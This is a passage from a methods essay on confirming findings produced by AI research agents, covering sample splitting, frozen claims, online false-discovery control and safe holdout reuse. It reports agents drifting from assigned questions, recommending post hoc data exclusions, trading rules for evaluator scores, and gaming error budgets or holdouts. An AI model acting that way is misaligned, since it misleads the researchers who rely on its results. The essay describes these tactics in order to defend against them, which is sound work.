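The calculation above follows one that the statistician David Cox published in 1975. Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, restates it. Cox considered m populations, of which one has a mean above zero. The researcher uses a fraction p of the data to pick the population with the largest mean, and tests that population on the rest. If Δ is the expected score of the real effect on all the data, in standard errors, the chance of picking the right population and getting a significant result is

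Φ(Δ√(1 − p) − z) × ∫ Φ(v)^(m−1) φ(v − Δ√p) dv.

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution, and z is the score needed to pass (1.64 for a one-sided test at 0.05). The part before the integral is the power of the final test, and the integral is the chance that the real effect ranks first. In the prompt example with one edit carried forward, m = 200, Δ = 3.16 and p = 0.5.

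Cox found that splitting was about 80% efficient. For instance, with ten populations, Δ = 4 and a threshold of 0.01, a split that used 40% of the data for selection found the effect 64% of the time, compared with 82% for an exact test on all the data. Splitting does worse in the prompt example (23% against 38%) because there are many more candidates and the effect is weaker.

Cox also pointed out that two people who analyze the same data in the same way can get different answers if they split it differently. Vovk split simulated datasets 100 times each and found that whether a result was significant often depended heavily on the split. This gives an agent another forking path, since it could redraw the split until its claim passes the test. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the random seed beforehand.

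Vovk's own solution uses e-values. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis of no effect is true, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so a researcher can average over many splits and remove nearly all the randomness from splitting. But different splits may select different candidates, and the average can then show only that at least one candidate has an effect, not which one.

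Fafchamps and Labonne calculated the effect of splitting the sample in a typical economics experiment, in which a treatment might affect any of 100 outcomes but affects only one. The researcher tests all 100 on half of the sample at 0.05, then retests the significant ones on the other half. A false hypothesis passes both tests with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the chance of at least one false positive among the 99 false hypotheses falls from 99.4% to 21.9%. A Bonferroni correction in the second half brings it below 5%.

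With that correction, power exceeds 80% for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations once the sample reaches about 3,000. An effect of 0.1 needs a sample of 10,000 or more. When all the outcomes are known, testing them on the full data with a correction is still more powerful than splitting. For an effect of 0.2 and a sample of 3,000, Fafchamps and Labonne's formulas give a power of about 87% for the split and 98% for Bonferroni-corrected tests of all 100 outcomes on the whole sample.

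Of the three splits tested (30/70, 50/50 and 70/30), 50/50 had the most power. Relaxing the threshold on the search data from 0.05 to 0.10 slightly reduced power, because more false hypotheses reached the held-out data and made the correction there stricter. A lenient search threshold therefore works best when something else limits the number of hypotheses passed on for confirmation.

The split compares more favorably with a short preregistered plan. Suppose the researcher registers only 10 of the 100 outcomes, to avoid a harsh correction, and tests those on the full sample. With an effect of 0.1 and a sample of 7,000, this plan has more power than the split only if there is at least a 60% chance that the affected outcome is among the ten. With an effect of 0.3 and more than 2,000 observations, the researcher would have to be almost certain of having included it.

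Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder combined registration with sample splitting in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (2017). In their hybrid design, researchers register the hypotheses they already consider likely or important, and split the data to find and test others. Anderson and Magruder found that this design can have more power than any plan that relies on registration alone. It suits research with agents, since people often begin with a few firm hypotheses and want the agent to look for more.

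Researchers can also get more power from a split without loosening the limit on false positives. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) shows that ordinary splitting wastes power because the researcher may carry too few hypotheses forward. The researcher can recover some of that power by freezing a second list along with the first and testing it only if every claim on the first list passes. Both lists can use the full alpha of 0.05, and the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%.

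### Methods that waste less data

When data is split, the test ignores any remaining information in the search data about the chosen claim. Data carving recovers part of this information by selecting a claim using part of the data, then testing it on all of the data with a calculation that accounts for the selection.

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, illustrate this with two measurements of the same quantity, where the researcher pursues the question only if the first measurement is above 3. A split discards the first measurement and builds a confidence interval from the second. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement would have passed anyway, so the selection barely distorts it and it is almost as informative as the second. Discarding it then makes the interval about 41% longer than it needs to be. If the true value is far below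 3, the first measurement passed only because it was unusually high, and it adds almost no information.

Carving, like the correction for selectively reported p-values, works only if the selection rule is known. *Data fission* (2021) notes that researchers must therefore fix the selection procedure at the outset. An operator could try to learn an agent's rule by rerunning the search on simulated data and counting how often the agent picks the same claim, but an agent that writes its own hypotheses may never produce exactly the same claim twice.

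Data thinning doesn't restrict the search, and it works even when there are no separate observations to divide. Suppose researchers have only one overall score for each method and know its standard error. For each method, they draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to that standard error. They give the agent the score plus the random number and keep the score minus the random number for the test. If the errors in the scores are normally distributed, the two versions are independent, because the negative covariance from the added noise cancels the positive covariance from the shared error. Each version is as noisy as a score from half the data.

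Thinning can also be better than splitting when the claim concerns a small group. Neufeld and colleagues simulated searches for subgroups among 200 observations. An ordinary split sometimes left no confirmation observations in a subgroup, so the confidence interval was infinitely wide. With thinning, every observation contributed to both stages, so this never happened. But thinning requires assumptions that splitting does not. For normally distributed data, researchers must know the size of the noise, and no version of thinning works on a single pass/fail result.

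Cross-fitting uses every observation for both searching and testing, but never tests a finding on the data that produced it. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, search on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. They then combine the five results. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues popularized the method in economics with *Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters* (2018). In that paper, the claim is fixed in advance, for example about the effect of a training course on wages, and researchers search only for the best way to adjust for background variables.

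With an open-ended agent, each of the five searches would start in a fresh session and might end with a different claim. The combined result would then measure how well the agent's searches do on average, which is useful for deciding whether to use the agent, but it would not confirm any one of the five claims.

### Kinds of fresh data

Confirmation data can be fresh in several ways, and each exposes different errors. Rerunning the same model on the same tasks is the weakest check. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. On a random sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. Averaging over ten runs reduces this to 3.3 points, but no number of runs brings it below 3, because the sample may by chance contain too many of the easier tasks.

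In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents redesign systems that control robots in simulation, then froze the best designs and scored each one three times on the episodes used in the search and three times on new ones. One redesign of a navigation system called SmartWay gained an average of 4.0 points on the search episodes, but on new episodes its success rate fell 9.0 points, from 27.7% to 18.7%. If the gain had come from selection bias alone, the redesign should have scored about the same as the original on new episodes, so it had probably adapted to the search episodes in a way that hurt its performance on others. Three redesigns of another navigation system, MapGPT, kept gains of 5.1 to 6.6 points on new episodes.

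The table ranks the kinds of fresh data from weakest to strongest, except for new models, which are a separate kind of check.

| What is fresh | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same tasks | Run-to-run noise | A lucky or unrepresentative choice of tasks |
| New rows or tasks from the same source | Run-to-run noise and overfitting to the search tasks | Faults that affect the whole source |
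| Later dates from the same source | The above, and patterns that held only for a time | Lasting faults in how the source measures or samples |
| New datasets from other sources | The above, and the peculiarities of one source | Faults that all the sources share |
| New models | Dependence on the model used in the search | Overfitting to the tasks, if the tasks stay the same |

New rows are useful only if they differ from the old ones. Zhou and colleagues made no holdout for one robot-arm benchmark because its episodes were nearly identical, so a design that had overfitted to some of them would probably have passed a test on the rest. New rows also share any confounding in the source, as in the coffee and smoking example.

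A stronger check may require testing outside the original setting. Zhou and colleagues tried some of the agents' changes on physical robots. One change to how MapGPT processed its observations raised the success rate on two robots. Two changes to ExploreEQA, a question-answering system, brought no improvement on physical robots. A redesign that included them had gained 3.3 points on new simulated episodes, but the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

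If an agent develops a training method on one small model, researchers can test the method on a second model. A gain there suggests that the method doesn't rely on some oddity of the first. Researchers should also use new tasks, because a method tuned to the old tasks could look good on both models.

### Shin's forecasting study

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) tested an agent's discoveries on data from later dates. The study builds on autoresearch, the open-source loop that Karpathy used to speed up training of a small language model. In autoresearch, a person writes instructions in a text file, and an agent edits a single training script. Each version of the script trains a model for five minutes and is scored on how well the model predicts a validation text. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves, restores the previous version if it doesn't, and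 tries again. Because the agent uses the validation text to choose edits at every step, the basic loop has no confirmatory stage.

Shin adapted the loop to economics and added a holdout. The working folder held four main files: the instructions, a script the agent could edit, an evaluator it was not allowed to change, and a log of every attempt. The task was to combine the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average is famously hard to beat. In 2019, Diebold and Shin proposed peLASSO, a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. It has two settings, and they chose the values that worked best in hindsight. Shin asked the agent to find a rule for choosing the settings from past data alone.

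The agent was Claude Code running Opus 4.6. It ran three independent searches of 232, 228 and 201 experiments, 661 in all. The evaluator scored each script by its root-mean-square error over 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, and gave the script only the data available before each forecast. After the searches ended, Shin assembled data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 and scored the final scripts on them.

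The table gives the errors in percentage points of growth. The figures in brackets are relative to the simple average, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 | Holdout p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.504 (1.000) | 2.979 (1.000) | 1.120 (1.000) | – |
| Run 1 | 1.291 (0.858) | 2.816 (0.945) | 0.965 (0.861) | 0.177 |
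| Run 2 | 0.767 (0.510) | 2.417 (0.811) | 0.827 (0.739) | 0.127 |
| Run 3 | 1.216 (0.808) | 3.244 (1.089) | 1.305 (1.165) | 0.852 |

All three runs beat the simple average on the search data. On the holdout, Run 2's advantage shrank from 49% to 19% and Run 1's from 14% to about 6%, but both still did better than the best methods in the 2019 paper. Run 3 had beaten the simple average by 19% during the search, more than Run 1 had, but was 9% worse than the average on the holdout.

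Shin then removed parts of the winning scripts to see what had helped. Run 3 had ended by blending its forecast with one from a second method, which reduced its search error but made it less accurate on the holdout. Versions without the blend were only 0.5% to 2% worse than the simple average. Run 2's success came mostly from a step that corrected each forecast by 80% of the latest error. Without that step, its holdout advantage fell from 19% to 1%.

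None of these holdout results is statistically significant. The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests of whether each method beats the simple average over the whole holdout, and the lowest is 0.127. Shin warns that the tests have low power, because there are only 36 quarters and the errors in neighbouring quarters are related. The pandemic makes this worse, since the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error. If Run 2's advantage is real and stays the same size, the test would probably need at least twice as many quarters to reach 0.05.

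Run 3's failure is no more certain than Run 2's success. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources with revised growth figures, Run 3 went from 9% worse than the simple average to 4% better over the whole holdout. With 2020 excluded, it was still 20% worse than the simple average. The results of Run 1 and Run 2 barely changed.

The log also shows that the agent drifted from the question. The instructions ruled out combining peLASSO with other methods, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. In Run 2, the agent gave up on choosing peLASSO's settings and built a different method, which ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy. The holdout result is therefore evidence for the new method, not for a solution to the original tuning problem.

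Shin also cautions that the language model may have known about the holdout period, 2017 to 2025, from its training, even though the data were not in the agent's folder. Even without remembering exact growth figures, a model that knew about the collapse and rebound of 2020 might favour methods that react quickly to recent errors, as Run 2's does. There is no evidence that this happened, but the holdout cannot rule it out. Quarters after the model's training data ends would be a cleaner test, but there are only four a year.

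## Fixing the claim before the confirmatory test

A holdout protects against false positives only if researchers fix the claim before anyone looks at the confirmation data. At the end of the search, they therefore record the claim, the code and the decision rule in a form they cannot alter, and only then run the test. If they leave a choice open, they can make it after seeing the result, which reintroduces the forking-paths problem.

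### What to freeze

| Frozen item | What can happen if researchers leave it open |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and direction | They count a change either way as support. A one-sided test in whichever direction the data point has a false positive rate of 10%, not 5%. |
| Metric | They report whichever measure improved. With five unrelated metrics, the false positive rate is 23%. |
| Baseline | They pick a weak comparison, which makes any method look good. |
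| Exclusions | They drop the data that count against the claim. |
| Code | They look for bugs only when the result disappoints, and each corrected version is another try. |
| Model version | They try several models and report the one that worked. |
| Prompts | They reword the prompt until the effect appears. |
| Seeds and sample size | They stop once the result is significant. Checking a two-sided test after each of five equal batches raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. |
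| Decision rule | They call a near miss a success. |

Excluding data after seeing the results is especially tempting because a good reason is easy to find. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. One user had asked it to look for valid reasons to drop a particular date. An agent can probably find one for any date, such as a holiday or a server fault, so the rule for dropping days has to be set before anyone sees the results.

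### From a vague finding to a frozen claim

Suppose an agent has tried 150 training methods and reports that training on examples of self-correction "seems to make the model less sycophantic". In its best run, the trained model agreed with 31% of users' false statements, compared with 40% for a control model. No test could refute the claim as worded. A frozen version might read:

> Fine-tuning this checkpoint on these 2,000 examples, with this script, makes it agree with fewer false statements than fine-tuning it on 2,000 ordinary conversations does. The test uses seven pairs of models, with seeds 1 to 7. Each pair answers its own 300 new questions, and this grader model marks the answers using this prompt. An unreadable answer gets one retry and counts as agreement if it is still unreadable. The test supports the claim if the 90% confidence interval for the average reduction is entirely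 above zero. If it isn't, the claim fails if the interval is entirely below 3 points. Any other result is inconclusive.

The researchers choose the number of pairs to allow for selection bias. The 9-point reduction was the best of 150, so they plan for a true reduction of 4.5 points. If the reduction varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 4 points, a test with four pairs would detect a true reduction of 9 points about 95% of the time, but one of 4.5 points only about half the time. With seven pairs, the test would detect the smaller reduction about 83% of the time.

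A third verdict is useful because a test can fail to support a claim without giving evidence against it. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, fixed a rule that allowed this verdict before testing two predictions about simulated economies of language-model agents. The first prediction allowed a deviation of up to 0.05, and the largest observed was 0.046. That pass was so narrow that it would mean little if Qian had set the limit afterwards. The second prediction applied only to populations whose members kept differing in their goals. The agents' goals converged too much to test it in all 72 runs, so the verdict was "cannot answer".

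### Preregistering experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for studies in which AI agents are the subjects. Researchers record every prompt verbatim and give the exact model version, because a provider may change the model behind a general name. They also specify the sampling settings, the token and retry limits, how they will treat refusals and, if a language model grades the answers, the grader's version and prompt.

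The template also has a record of pilot runs, in which researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is legitimate, but readers should know that the registered prompt may be the one that happened to work. When an agent does the search, its log can supply this record, if one was kept. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an analyst who asks an AI assistant for one analysis after another by default leaves no record of the abandoned ones.

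Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes a hidden search easier, and that publishing the final code does not help, because anyone who reruns it repeats the choices the search produced.

Because these experiments cost little, researchers can run one in full, see that it works and register it afterwards. The template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, but outsiders cannot check it. Thomas and colleagues propose testing on the next language model to be released, which avoids this problem. In their set of models, the median wait for a new one was about ten days. The registration has to define the qualifying models precisely enough for a stranger to apply the definition to any new release.

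They tried the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, a model judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. A prompt and its settings counted as a successful hack if the model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs. Of 44 such hacks, 32 (73%) failed on the next model. This is close to the 69% expected from luck alone, since a model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time. Testing on a new model evidently removes lucky results, but it may be less effective against a prompt that biases most models in the same direction.

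### Ways to enforce the freeze

The simplest way to enforce a freeze is to make changes visible. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, studied how a language model should answer when a retrieved document contradicts what it learned in training. Before each outside test, they listed the system, the competing methods, the data, the scoring program and the hypotheses in a file with a hash of each part. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. Qian instead committed each plan to a public repository before the runs it covered. However, a hash doesn't show when a file was written, and authors can set the dates on their own commits. To prove the timing, they need a dated copy that someone else holds, such as an entry in a public registry.

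Other systems make the agent commit to predictions during the search. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent develop controllers for spacecraft. Before every run, the agent had to fill in a form stating its hypothesis, the expected mechanism and a numerical result that would count as failure. This makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing run as a partial success. The runs were still exploratory, because the agent used each result to choose the next run. At the end, the software retrained the best configurations with new seeds and accepted one only if its average beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the baseline's run-to-run noise. The winning controller for one task beat it by about 15 standard deviations. The agent could not change the dataset or the evaluation, so the new seeds would expose a lucky training run but might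 miss overfitting to those fixed test conditions.

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen et al., 2026) applies a similar rule to whole lines of research. Its agents search for better ways to select and use training data. Each research plan states a hypothesis, the expected observations and the conditions for rejecting the hypothesis. To change the hypothesis, an agent must open a new plan. A separate agent analyzes the results without seeing the hypothesis, so the hypothesis cannot bias its interpretation.

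An agent can break written rules more easily than rules enforced by code. Shin warns that an agent may trade off written instructions against a better score from the fixed evaluator. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) proposes building the statistical rules into the software that runs the agent. Every confirmatory test goes through one function, which runs the test, calculates the threshold from the results so far, decides whether the claim passes and updates the error budget. The function is written in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program that tries to skip one of these steps. The agent writes only the code for its proposed improvement. A fixed program passes search data to that code, then applies its own statistical test to the confirmation data, so the agent cannot choose an easier test or a looser threshold.

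Such software enforces a bad test as strictly as a good one. An earlier version of Sargsyan's program used a t-test that treated overlapping slices of the data as independent. On five proposed improvements to a wine classifier, this test gave three p-values below 0.0001, while a valid test on separate data gave none below 0.12. In simulations with no real effect, the faulty test produced false positives 37% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Sargsyan also notes that the software cannot detect when the agent has made a baseline artificially weak. People still have to check the test and the baseline before they freeze them.

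### Error control for a stream of claims

A pipeline may test claims for months, and nobody knows at the start how many it will test, so researchers cannot use an ordinary Bonferroni correction, which depends on that number. They could divide a total significance level of 0.05 among an endless series of tests, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, but later claims would have almost no chance of passing.

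Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods that control a different quantity. Let R be the number of claims confirmed so far and V the number of those that are false. The false discovery rate is

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where E means the average over repetitions of the whole process. This is the expected share of confirmed claims that are false, and it counts as zero when no claim passes. In the earlier example of 10,000 hypotheses with a prior of 1%, 495 of the 575 confirmed claims were false, so the false discovery rate was about 86%.

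In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, researchers start with a budget of alpha. Each test uses some of it, and each confirmed claim adds some back. Alpha can be added back because a longer list of confirmed claims can contain more false ones without increasing the share that are false.

LORD, a later rule of this kind, is easy to follow with a simple schedule. The researchers want a false discovery rate of at most 0.05 and start with an allowance of 0.025. They assign half of it to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. Each confirmed claim adds another allowance of 0.025, which they divide in the same way from the next test onwards. The threshold for a claim is the sum of the shares assigned to its test. Claim 2 below gets 0.00625 from the first allowance and 0.0125 from the second, so its threshold is 0.01875. The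 last column shows the thresholds if they instead divided 0.05 by the same schedule and added nothing for confirmed claims.

| Claim | p-value | Threshold with refunds | Result | Threshold without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Confirmed | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0188 | Not confirmed | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.0094 | Not confirmed | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0047 | Confirmed | 0.0031 |
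| 5 | 0.011 | 0.0148 | Confirmed | 0.0016 |

Claim 5 passes only because claim 4 did. Claim 2 fails here but would have passed at a fixed threshold of 0.05. Halving is very strict after a run of failures. If the first ten claims failed, the eleventh would need a p-value of about 0.00001. Practical schedules lower the threshold more slowly.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. Testing each at the 0.05 level found 64% of the true ones, about 128, but 41% of the confirmed claims were false. LORD reduced the false discovery rate to 1.1% but found only 29% of the true ones, about 58. A pipeline that screens its hypotheses on search data first would lose fewer true ones to LORD, because only claims that reach the confirmatory stage use up the error budget.

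*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) gives two conditions for the guarantee. The p-values must be independent, and the first pot plus the reward must not exceed the target rate. Independence is hard to achieve when an agent chooses its next claim after seeing the last one's result. Sargsyan's design reserves a separate slice of the confirmation data for each claim in advance, so with ten claims each test gets only a tenth of the data.

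Researchers could also cheat the error budget by abandoning a test that is going badly and not counting it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes audit rules for research agents under which every confirmatory test that starts uses up its share of the budget, even if nobody finishes it.

The false discovery rate is an average over all the confirmed claims, so an agent could exploit it by submitting obviously true claims to earn budget and spending that budget on speculative ones. If 95 obviously true claims and five speculative ones pass, and all five speculative ones are false, still only 5% of the confirmed claims are false. Keeping a separate budget for each kind of claim would prevent this.

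### After a failed confirmation

A failed confirmation may mean that the claim is false or that the test had too little power, and researchers should report it in either case. If a machine crashes before producing a result, they can rerun the frozen test unchanged. If they see a result and then test the same claim again on new data, they have to count both attempts. A false claim tested three times at the 0.05 level has a 14% chance of passing at least once.

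They may also revise the claim. The data that refuted it can help them see what went wrong, but those data then become search data. Ding and colleagues say that, in their own system, held-out results that guide a later revision count as feedback from the search, and the revision needs a fresh held-out evaluation.

Pham and Tran, for example, ran a preregistered test on 2,432 questions in which their system scored 21.8 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), while the best competing method scored 45.9. They traced much of the failure to one component. On 493 questions, it chose a name the model had noted on the way to an answer, and only 14.6% of those choices were right. When they stopped it from choosing such names and rescored the same outputs, the score of one version of the system rose from 23.9 to 46.5.

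Pham and Tran had found the repair by studying the same questions that produced the 46.5 score, so they didn't report that score as the system's true performance. They labelled the analysis post hoc (done after seeing the results), retrained the component and tested it on a new benchmark. They predicted that the revised system would beat a plain one and at least match the best competing method. With the smaller of their two language models, it beat the plain system by 11.1 points but trailed the best competing method by 19.7. The new benchmark then exposed another fault. They fixed it using only their own development data, and still stated that the benchmark was not evidence for the fix.

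### Freezing and good judgement

This strictness is a problem when researchers discover a mistake in their plan after the freeze, because following the plan would produce a number they know to be wrong. Vaccaro accepts that preregistration will occasionally have this effect. Researchers can avoid some of these cases by registering rules for foreseeable problems, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%. In other cases, Vaccaro would let them depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. Researchers can still report unexpected findings as long as the paper labels them exploratory.

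One of Qian's original criteria was mathematically impossible to meet, and Qian corrected it before running the experiment it applied to, so the correction could not have favoured either outcome. A change made after the results are in could favour one, and disclosing the change does not restore the 5% false positive rate.

Pham and Tran had to make a change of the second kind. After reading the scores on the new benchmark, they found that their frozen scoring program kept only the first part of any answer written as a list. This hardly affected their own system, but it lowered the plain system's score to −70.2, compared with −40.2 when the program read whole answers. Following the plan strictly would have given their system a lead of 41 points instead of 11. They published both sets of scores and labelled the corrected set post hoc.

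Readers can trust this deviation more than most because it made the authors' result look weaker. When a late change turns a failure into a success, the new analysis is only a candidate for another confirmatory test.

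## Using the same confirmation data more than once

A revised claim needs another confirmatory test, but researchers often have no fresh data left, so they may reuse the same holdout. This would be safe if they had written down all their claims before first looking at it, because they could correct for the number of tests. In adaptive reuse, results from earlier tests on the holdout help shape the new claims, and the usual correction no longer controls the false positive rate.

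### Why counting the tests is not enough

Suppose a holdout has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no method has a true accuracy above 50%. An agent submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and gets a score for each. It keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. The kept lists average 50.6%, but the majority vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined list should score about 61% on the holdout.

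A Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests would accept any score above 53.1%, so the combined list passes easily, even though it would be right only half the time on new questions. The correction assumes that the agent chose every list without information about the holdout. That was true of the 1,000 random lists, and the best of them should score only about 52.6%. But the agent built the combined list from 1,000 answers about the holdout.

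In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran this attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The combined list got an inflated score on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000.

An analyst can get the same result without a deliberate attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a common routine on pure noise, using 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, with 10,000 examples for the search and 10,000 for the holdout. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label, checks on the holdout that each correlation is large enough and has the same sign, and combines the 500 strongest that pass into a classifier. The classifier then scores over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy is 50%, because the analyst used the same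 holdout to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

Each answer tells the agent something about the holdout, and Dwork and colleagues show how to count that information. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences, so the agent could now be proposing at most 1,024 different claims. Dividing alpha by 1,024 for the next test keeps the overall false positive rate at or below the original alpha. In general, k bits of earlier answers can multiply the false positive rate by up to 2^k.

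A score carries many more bits than a yes-or-no answer. A score on 4,000 questions can take 4,001 values, so ten scores allow about 10^36 sequences. A method would have to score about 10 points above chance to pass a test corrected for that many sequences, compared with about 3 points after ten yes-or-no answers.

Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, use the same idea to bound selection bias. They study how developers choose examples for a language model's prompt, but the argument covers other kinds of selection. If a selection uses I nats of information about n test items (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and each item's score lies between 0 and 1, the selected score exceeds the true score by at most √(I / (2n)) on average. Picking the best of 150 methods uses at most ln 150 = 5.0 nats, so with 1,000 items the bias is at most 5.0 points, compared with 4.2 in the earlier calculation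 for 150 independent scores. Li and Long also prove that some searches come close to the limit. Information from successive rounds adds up, so many small looks at the data can allow as much bias as one large one.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

If the harm comes from information, one remedy is to release less of it. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the researcher's access to the holdout. The researcher submits a model, and Thresholdout compares its score on the search data with its score on the holdout. If the difference is below a threshold with random noise added, it returns the search score, so the researcher learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

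With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy in the pure-noise simulation, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a weak but real link to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout can check a number of models that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit. But the published theorem requires about 108 million holdout examples to guarantee answers within 4 points on 1,000 models, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. In the simulation, Thresholdout still worked with 10,000 holdout examples and settings looser than the proof allows. The theorem has to hold for every possible analyst, so it probably requires far more examples than ordinary analysts need.

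Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. They designed it for sites such as Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder releases a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the team's previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can set a new best at most about 100 times, however often it submits, and a submission that doesn't set one reveals very little. For k submissions and n holdout items, the worst-case error is of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random lists produces an error of order √(k / n), which grows much faster with k.

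This guarantee assumes that each participant has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the holdout must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share findings but use separate Ladders are equivalent to one participant with several accounts, so a team of five would need about five times as much holdout data as a single agent.

No such mechanism can protect every search. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions from n samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to about n², which known methods can nearly reach. If the researcher fixes the questions in advance,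 plain sample averages can answer exponentially many.

In Hardt and Ullman's proof, a hostile analyst knows the population from which the sample was drawn. The analyst uses the answers to identify the items in the sample one by one, then asks a question on which those items are unrepresentative. The limit is n² questions for a holdout of n items, or a million questions for 1,000 items, so an ordinary search is unlikely to reach it by accident. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best score so far instead of scoring every submission.

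### How much benchmarks overfit in practice

All these limits describe the worst case. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted, and the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because an analyst who uses the holdout only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

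Larger studies have found similar results. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy on one of them, ImageNet, fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. This suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, since overfitting should have hurt some models much more than others. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 100 of them gives far fewer than 100 independent chances of a high score by luck.

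Automated tuning has a slightly worse record with reused data. In 2025, Lennart Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed many searches over model settings and found that overfitting to the validation data was common but usually mild. In some cases, though, the search chose settings that did worse than the defaults.

Agents can query a test set far more often than people do. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks, with unlimited submissions and a validation score after each one. Whenever an agent sets a new best, the benchmark also scores the submission on hidden test data, without showing the agent the result. Average performance on the hidden data kept rising throughout the 24 hours. In at least one run, on speeding up a language model, the hidden score fell even though the validation score had improved. Bespoke Labs also measured the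 gap between validation and hidden scores for each model, but noted that a gap alone does not prove overfitting, because the hidden data may be harder.

### Short descriptions and overfitting

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an explanation for this record, which is that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. Suppose a model can depend on the reused data only through a description, and there are N possible descriptions, listed before anyone sees the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of all N resulting models is within

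√(ln(2N / δ) / (2n))

of their true error, where n is the number of test items. The bound depends on how many descriptions are possible and makes no reference to how long the search took.

In the main experiment, an agent running Claude Opus improved models on eight datasets. These covered census records, gene expression, sentiment, image classification (two datasets), image generation, language modelling and reward modelling (predicting which answers people prefer). The agent made as many as several hundred attempts on each dataset and saw a score from the same validation set after every attempt. Whenever it set a new best score, another agent compressed its method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model using only this prompt and the training data.

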